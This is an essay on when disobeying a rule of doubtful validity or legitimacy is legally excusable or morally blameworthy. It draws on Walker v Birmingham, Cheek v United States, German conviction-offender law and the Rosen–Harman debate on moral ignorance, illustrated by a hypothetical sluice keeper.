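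Boddington's conviction still stood, because the Lords thought that banning smoking in carriages was one way of regulating travel on the railway, so the notices were lawful.

The right he established has exceptions. In *R v Wicks*, decided shortly before, a planning authority had ordered a man to remove the part of a building above a certain height. He appealed to the minister, lost, and still did not comply. At his criminal trial he tried to argue that the authority had acted in bad faith, but the judge would not hear the argument, and the Lords upheld the conviction. The order was addressed to him personally, and planning law gave him ample opportunity to challenge it. If the river board wrote to the keeper by name and a statute gave her a right of appeal, a criminal court might refuse to hear her argument about the quorum.

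Lord Browne-Wilkinson doubted that courts should treat an invalid rule as never having had any effect, because people will have arranged their lives around it. People have done the same with the board's timetable, so even if the keeper escapes conviction for disobedience because the board lacked a quorum, she still has to look out for cattle on the low meadows.

### Walker and the Birmingham injunction

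The US Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), which arose from the marches for which Martin Luther King went to jail. Birmingham's ordinance, as quoted by MTSU, let the city commission refuse a parade permit whenever it judged that public welfare, decency, morals or even "convenience" required it. When a representative of the civil rights marchers asked for a permit, police commissioner Eugene "Bull" Connor told her that he would "picket you over to the City Jail".

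On 10 April 1963, city officials asked a state judge for an injunction, a court order that forbids named people to do something. The judge granted it without hearing the other side. The officials had named 139 people and two organisations, and the order forbade parades without a permit, according to the opinions on FindLaw. Several ministers held a press conference, called the order "raw tyranny", and marched on Good Friday and Easter Sunday. At their hearing for contempt of court, they argued that both the injunction and the ordinance requiring permits were unconstitutional. The judge refused to consider this and asked only whether he had had jurisdiction to issue the order and whether they had knowingly disobeyed it. He sentenced each of them to five days in jail and a $50 fine.

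The Supreme Court upheld the convictions five to four. Justice Stewart, writing for the majority, accepted that the ordinance and the injunction both raised serious constitutional questions, but said the ministers should have asked the Alabama courts to lift the injunction before disobeying it. He thought nobody may be the judge in his own case, however righteous his motives. Alabama had applied the same rule to members of a white supremacist organisation. A federal court had convicted a man who told a crowd in Tennessee that an order against obstructing school desegregation did not mean anything.

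Stewart set limits on the rule. The court that issues the order must have jurisdiction, and the case might have been different if the injunction had been "transparently invalid" or if the ministers had gone to court first and met delay or obstruction.

Chief Justice Warren, dissenting, pointed out that people often test a statute by breaking it and defending themselves in court, and that nobody considers this disrespectful to the legislature. He argued that the ministers had done the same with an injunction that merely copied the ordinance, and that any city could now protect an unconstitutional ordinance by asking a friendly judge to repeat it. He also noted that the marches had to take place at Easter to have their meaning. An Alabama appeal court had already overturned one minister's conviction under the ordinance itself. In 1969, according to the encyclopedia entry *Walker v. Birmingham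 388 U.S. 307 (1967)*, the Supreme Court held the ordinance unconstitutional in a case about the same events. The ministers' convictions for disobeying the injunction stood even though they had been right about the ordinance.

The Tennessee case is the best argument for Stewart's rule, because court orders would protect very little if everyone who disliked them could disobey first and argue later. But the rule is fair only if people have a real chance to argue beforehand. Wicks had appealed to a government minister and lost, whereas the Birmingham ministers learned of the order on Thursday at the earliest and marched on Friday. One of them had also said at the press conference that the state courts favoured the local police.

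### Why courts rarely hear arguments about legitimacy

Boddington and the ministers all appealed to a higher law that they accepted. Boddington relied on an Act of Parliament and did not deny Parliament's right to make it. The ministers relied on the Constitution and said they respected the federal courts. If the keeper says the meeting had no quorum, she is making the same kind of argument, because she is judging the board by the statute that created it.

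If a defendant objects that a statute came from an occupying army, the law gives the court no standard for testing her claim. A judge who accepted it would be saying that the state had no right to appoint him, and he would then have no authority to acquit her. Judges therefore don't rule on the question. In Germany, a woman led a group that considered the Federal Republic a mere commercial construct without "legitimacy" and wanted to set up its own state. The interior minister banned the group in 2020, but she kept running it and sold its members identity papers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld her conviction but set aside her sentence (BGH, 2023). It did not examine whether the ban was justified, because the ban had become final and a criminal court could disregard it only if it was so defective as to be void. The group's view of the state appears in the judgment only in the description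 of the group.

Judges can hardly be blamed for being unwilling to hear the question of whether their state is legitimate. But their silence is not evidence that it is, because a usurper's judges would be just as unwilling.

### Cheek's two beliefs

In the examples so far, the agent has been right about the rules, or has at least had a decent argument. John Cheek, an airline pilot, had a bad one. He filed tax returns until 1979 and then stopped. He had been attending seminars run by a group that believed the federal income tax was unconstitutional, and by mid-1980 he was claiming 60 withholding allowances. Courts rejected his arguments in at least four civil cases.

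Cheek could be convicted only if he had acted "willfully", which in American tax law means intentionally breaking a legal duty that one knows about. He told the jury he had sincerely believed that his wages were not "income" under the tax code and that the government was enforcing the tax laws unconstitutionally. The trial judge instructed the jury that an unreasonable belief was no defence, even if it was honest. The jurors twice told the judge they could not agree before they convicted him. At least two wrote notes saying he had probably been sincere.

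In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the majority of the US Supreme Court distinguished believing that the tax code does not tax wages from believing that the tax is unconstitutional. Someone who sincerely holds the first belief doesn't know that he has a duty to pay, even if his reasons are ridiculous. The jury should therefore have considered whether Cheek held it, although it was free to conclude that he was lying. His belief that the tax was unconstitutional was no defence. Justice White wrote that such claims reveal "full knowledge of the provisions at issue" and a considered conclusion that they are invalid. Cheek could have paid and sued for a refund, or challenged the tax in the Tax Court without paying first. Because he did neither properly, he had to take the risk of being wrong.

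Justice Scalia thought this distinction made no sense. A person who believes a statute is unconstitutional believes it imposes no legal duty, so he does not knowingly break one. If ignorance of the text excuses him, a mistake about its validity should too. Scalia also worried that taxpayers might now become criminals by ignoring an official ruling they honestly thought contradicted the tax code. Justice Blackmun thought the majority had been too generous. He found it incomprehensible that a competent adult could claim, more than 70 years after the income tax began, not to know that wages were income.

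Scalia is right about the word "willfully", because a person can know that a rule exists without knowing that he is bound by it. The Court's better reason is procedural and resembles Stewart's in *Walker*. A person who knows that he and the government disagree about a rule's validity knows that there is a dispute to settle, and Cheek had inexpensive and safe ways to settle it. On that reasoning, someone with no such way would have a stronger claim to be excused, but White did not make that distinction. He added that it makes no difference whether the claim of invalidity is frivolous or has substance. Cheek could still ask the judge to rule on the constitutional question, and he would have gone free if he had been right. The Court sent the case back, and a second jury convicted him.

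If the offence requires wilfulness and the keeper honestly thought that the order covered only the upper sluices, she could use the first half of *Cheek*. She could not use it to argue that the board is illegitimate, because making that argument shows that she fully understood the order.

### Offenders from conviction in German law

German lawyers call someone like her an *Überzeugungstäter*, or offender from conviction. Ebert (1975), in *Der Überzeugungstäter in der neueren Rechtsentwicklung*, defines this offender as a person who knows a criminal law well but breaks it because his moral, religious or political convictions seem to oblige him to. People can commit almost any crime from conviction, including theft, arson and murder.

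Mistakes about the law count for more in Germany than in England or most of the United States. Under section 17 of the *Criminal Code* (1998), someone who does not realise that she is acting unlawfully is not guilty if she could not have avoided the mistake. If she could have avoided it, the court may reduce her sentence. The test for an unavoidable mistake is strict. According to BGH (2019), she must have used all her powers of thought and settled any doubts by reflection or, where necessary, reliable expert advice.

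But an offender who acts from conviction does not make this kind of mistake. In BGH (2024), a rape case, the judges said that anyone who thinks he is morally entitled or even obliged to do something still knows that the law forbids it. To rule out the mistake, it is enough that he thought his act might be unlawful and went ahead anyway.

In May 2023, German police stopped a man who denied that the Federal Republic exists. He showed them a plastic card from the "Kingdom of Germany", which one officer at first took for a real identity card. A local court fined him 1,275 euros for using a forged document. He said he had read judgments according to which this was not a crime. The trial judges accepted that he might have been mistaken, but did not reduce his penalty. Bavaria's highest court approved this on appeal in *Urkundenfälschung durch Vorzeigen einer „Identitätskarte Königreich Deutschland“*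 (BayObLG, 2025), holding that someone so blinded by ideology that he thinks the law does not bind him deserves no leniency.

Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher who was Germany's minister of justice in 1922, wanted the law to treat people who broke it out of conviction differently from other offenders, without acquitting them. The criminal code of 1871 already punished certain crimes, including duelling, with a form of detention that carried no dishonour. Radbruch's draft of a new code would have replaced ordinary imprisonment with this kind of detention whenever the offender's decisive motive was that he felt obliged to act by his moral, religious or political convictions.

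Ebert recounts that an official draft of 1925 kept the proposal largely unchanged. Lawyers then argued about it fiercely, and the drafts of 1927 and 1930 replaced it with a test of whether the offender had "respectable" motives. After the Second World War, most members of a reform commission opposed special treatment, and the reformed code that took effect in 1975 left it out.

A court can condemn an ordinary criminal, such as Jakobs's murderous nephew, by standards that he shares, but it cannot do this with someone who rejects them. Radbruch's proposal is attractive because a court would acknowledge this difference by imposing a distinct penalty. But the proposal could also cover fanatics who kill out of conviction. Nationalists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in June 1922, while Radbruch was in office, and a killer who thought this his patriotic duty would seem to qualify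 for honourable confinement. The victim's family might reasonably object that the murder was not honourable.

The proposal works better for acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them, where only the state has a complaint. Even then, it would not always help the keeper. She would qualify if she opened the gate on Monday because she felt bound to save the farms. If she opened it only because she thought the board had no right to tell her what to do, she would go to an ordinary prison, because she felt free to open it but not obliged to.

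### Rosen and Zimmerman on moral ignorance

All these courts asked what the defendant knew about the law. Philosophers have asked whether people are to blame for wrongs that they do not know to be morally wrong. Michael Zimmerman, in an article of 1997, and Gideon Rosen, in one of 2003, defended an argument that would excuse a great many of them. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If someone does wrong because she is ignorant, she is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
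2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it results from some earlier fault for which she is to blame, such as failing to ask a question.
3. She is to blame for that earlier fault only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or if she is to blame for not knowing.
4. This cannot go back forever. So if she is to blame at all, at some point she did something that she knew was wrong.
5. All this holds for ignorance of moral truths as well as for ignorance of facts.

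It follows that sincere moral ignorance excuses a person unless it traces back to something she did against her own better judgement.

The argument is easiest to accept for ignorance of facts, such as whether a surveyor was in the culvert. Rosen's main example of moral ignorance is a slave owner in the ancient Near East. Everyone he has met takes slavery for granted, and it has never occurred to him that it might be wrong. He does a terrible wrong to the people he owns. But Rosen thinks it would be unfair to blame him, because he has not been careless in forming his views, and to know better he would have had to see through the assumptions of his whole society.

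Rosen concludes that we can seldom be confident that another person is to blame, because we seldom know enough about his past to tell whether he ever knowingly did wrong in the relevant way.

### Elizabeth Harman and other critics

Elizabeth Harman (2011) denies that moral ignorance excuses people the way factual ignorance does. She argues that people who act on false moral beliefs are often to blame for both the beliefs and the acts, even if they were responsible in how they formed and maintained those beliefs. On her view, blame depends on whether they care enough about the things that make acts right or wrong, such as other people's suffering. Someone who unknowingly gives a guest poisoned tea may care enough about the guest, but someone who knows the tea is poisoned and sees nothing wrong with poisoning the guest does not.

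One of Elizabeth Harman's later examples is Max, who works for a Mafia family. He sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's finances depend on it, and he would be ashamed to fail in this duty. If Rosen and Zimmerman are right, we must find out how Max came to believe this before we can blame him for a murder. Harman thinks we can blame him without knowing that.

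Nomy Arpaly defends a related view with the opposite case. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he ought to turn him in. Most readers admire Huck for it, because he responds to Jim as a person even though his moral opinions are wrong. If someone can deserve credit for an act he thinks is wrong, perhaps he can deserve blame for one he thinks is right.

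William FitzPatrick disputes the third premise. In his view, a person can be to blame for staying ignorant if she had the ability and opportunity to know better but failed to use them because of laziness, arrogance or a dislike of being contradicted. She need not have realised that she was doing anything wrong, and arrogant people rarely realise this.

Rosen can reply that the critics expect the impossible, since Max thinks that he ought to kill and could refuse only by acting against his conscience for no reason that he can see. This reply is strong for the slave owner but weaker for Max, who has had every chance to notice that his victims want to live. FitzPatrick's objection seems the most damaging, because it keeps the fair part of the argument, that people need a decent opportunity to learn, and drops the claim that they must at some point have knowingly done wrong.

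### False beliefs about legitimacy

Suppose the board does have authority, and the keeper sincerely believes that it does not. Her mistake is partly about facts, such as who appointed the board's members, and partly about the moral question of what gives anyone a right to rule. Wolff, Raz and Simmons studied the moral question at length and disagreed, so she can get it wrong without being careless or cruel.

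Elizabeth Harman's reason for blaming Max therefore does not apply to every mistake of this kind. A keeper who is wrong about the board may still care about her neighbours as much as she should. If she reads the charter, thinks hard about it, and then opens the gate on a Monday when doing so harms no one, both sides can agree that she is not to blame.

Rosen and Zimmerman would disagree with Elizabeth Harman about a keeper who denies the board's authority because its members come from the hill villages and she thinks hill people are unfit to govern. If her parents raised her to believe this and she never doubted it, Rosen and Zimmerman would excuse her. Harman would still blame her, because the belief is itself a form of contempt. Harman's judgement seems better here, at least if the keeper has met any hill people.

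Neither side would accept the keeper's opinion of the board as an excuse for flooding the field. Not knowing that the board has authority is different from not knowing that it is wrong to ruin somebody's crops. Rosen's view would excuse her only if she sincerely believed that flooding the field was all right, and her belief about the board gives her no reason to think so.

Rosen and Zimmerman's argument implies that the court in one of the German cases may have punished a man who was not to blame. The man with the plastic card knew that the law might forbid what he did, but perhaps he had never seen anything morally wrong with it. Someone who accepts their argument could defend the fine as a way of protecting real identity cards, but could hardly endorse the judges' remark that he deserved no leniency.

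### Acting without knowing whether the overseer is legitimate

Few people are as certain as Cheek. A more thoughtful keeper might put the chance that the board has authority at about 40 per cent. One natural way to take this into account is to weigh the wrong of disobedience by the chance that it is a wrong at all. If *p* is the probability that the board has authority, *D* is how bad it would be to disobey a board that has it, and *H* is the harm that other people can expect to suffer, then the moral cost of opening the gate is

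*p* × *D* + *H*.

The keeper's doubts about the board reduce only the first term. If *D* is 10, it contributes 4 instead of 10, but the neighbour's crops and the risk to anyone in the culvert still count in full. If waiting for the board's permission would harm the farms by 6, she may open the gate only if the harm to others is less than 2. If waiting a day would harm the farms by only 1, she should wait. So a person who is unsure about an overseer should usually comply when compliance does little harm.

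The numbers are invented, and probably no one can measure wrongs so exactly. Alexander Guerrero reached a similar conclusion without them in a 2007 article, arguing that someone who does not know whether killing a certain creature is wrong should not kill it, other things being equal. Elizabeth Harman objects to the whole approach. She thinks that what people ought to do depends on the moral truth and not on how likely they find it, because otherwise Max, who is sure of his duty, would be doing as he should. This is a strong objection to letting moral confidence justify anything, but the keeper still has to decide before she knows the truth, and caution towards the people downstream is wise whatever the truth about the board.

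An agent who defies the experts and acts on her own judgement should perhaps be held to a higher standard of care than one who follows them. German judges already expect more of people acting in the course of business, who, according to BGH (2020), have special duties to make enquiries before relying on their own view of the law.

The standard should not be raised, though, simply because she is disobedient. That would bring back part of the old maxim that a wrongdoer answers for everything, and it would punish her for rejecting the board even if she was right to. The standard can remain what a reasonable person would do in her position, but she has to do more to meet it. If she opens the gate on the board's day, she can rely to some extent on the board to have kept the surveyors away. On any other day nobody has done this, and the surveyors may have chosen that day because they expected the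 gate to be shut, so she has to check the culvert herself. Wolff's duty to find out what one ought to do has the same practical result.

An agent has a separate reason for caution if other people could act too. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called it the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose the river has five sluices, opening any one of them will flood the valley, and each keeper has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that this would be for the best. If the keepers judge independently and act alone, the chance that at least one of them floods the valley is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A keeper who opens her gate is likely to have made that mistake. If she finds that the other four have looked at the same facts and left their gates shut, she should be less sure of her judgment, whether or not anyone has authority over the five of them.

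### The keeper when she is right and when she is wrong

If the keeper is right that the order is legally void, an English court should acquit her of disobeying it, unless Parliament has provided another way to challenge such orders and barred her from challenging this one as a defence at her trial. If the order came from a judge and she never asked him to lift it, an American court might jail her even if she is right that it is void. If she is right only that the board is illegitimate, she has done no wrong by disobeying it, but a court will probably fine her. She has to pay for the field in either case.

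She might instead be reasonably wrong. Suppose the charter says the members appointed themselves, a good lawyer tells her this makes the order void, and a clerk later finds the record of a proper election. In England her mistake would generally be no defence, though a magistrate might fine her less. In Germany she might be acquitted because she took reliable advice. But her mistake would not help her there if she had known the order was valid law and had merely thought the board had no right to make it. Morally, she has wronged the board and owes it an explanation, but its officers have little reason to blame her once they have heard it.

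German law makes an unusual allowance for people who resist officials. Using force against an officer who is enforcing the law is a crime there, according to UNODC's *Obstruction of Justice*, but Lewik's *resisting enforcement officers section 113 german criminal code* adds that nobody is punishable under this section if the official act was unlawful. If the person wrongly thought it unlawful and could have avoided the mistake, the court may reduce the sentence. So if the keeper pushes away an officer who has come to padlock the gate, being right that his act was unlawful could acquit her of this offence, and even a careless mistake could reduce her sentence. The test is whether the officer was acting lawfully, not whether the state that employs him is legitimate.

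If she is unreasonably wrong, because she relied on a grudge against the chairman and never read the charter, she has no good legal defence and not much of a moral one. Rosen and Zimmerman would ask whether it ever occurred to her that she should read it. FitzPatrick would say that she had the charter in a drawer and every opportunity to read it.

She could also rely on the grudge and happen to be right. The board did appoint itself, although she does not know this. She owed it no obedience, so she has not wronged it, and its officers have no more claim on her than if she had studied the charter for a month. Her neighbours still have reason to worry about her, because she would have treated a board they had elected the same way.
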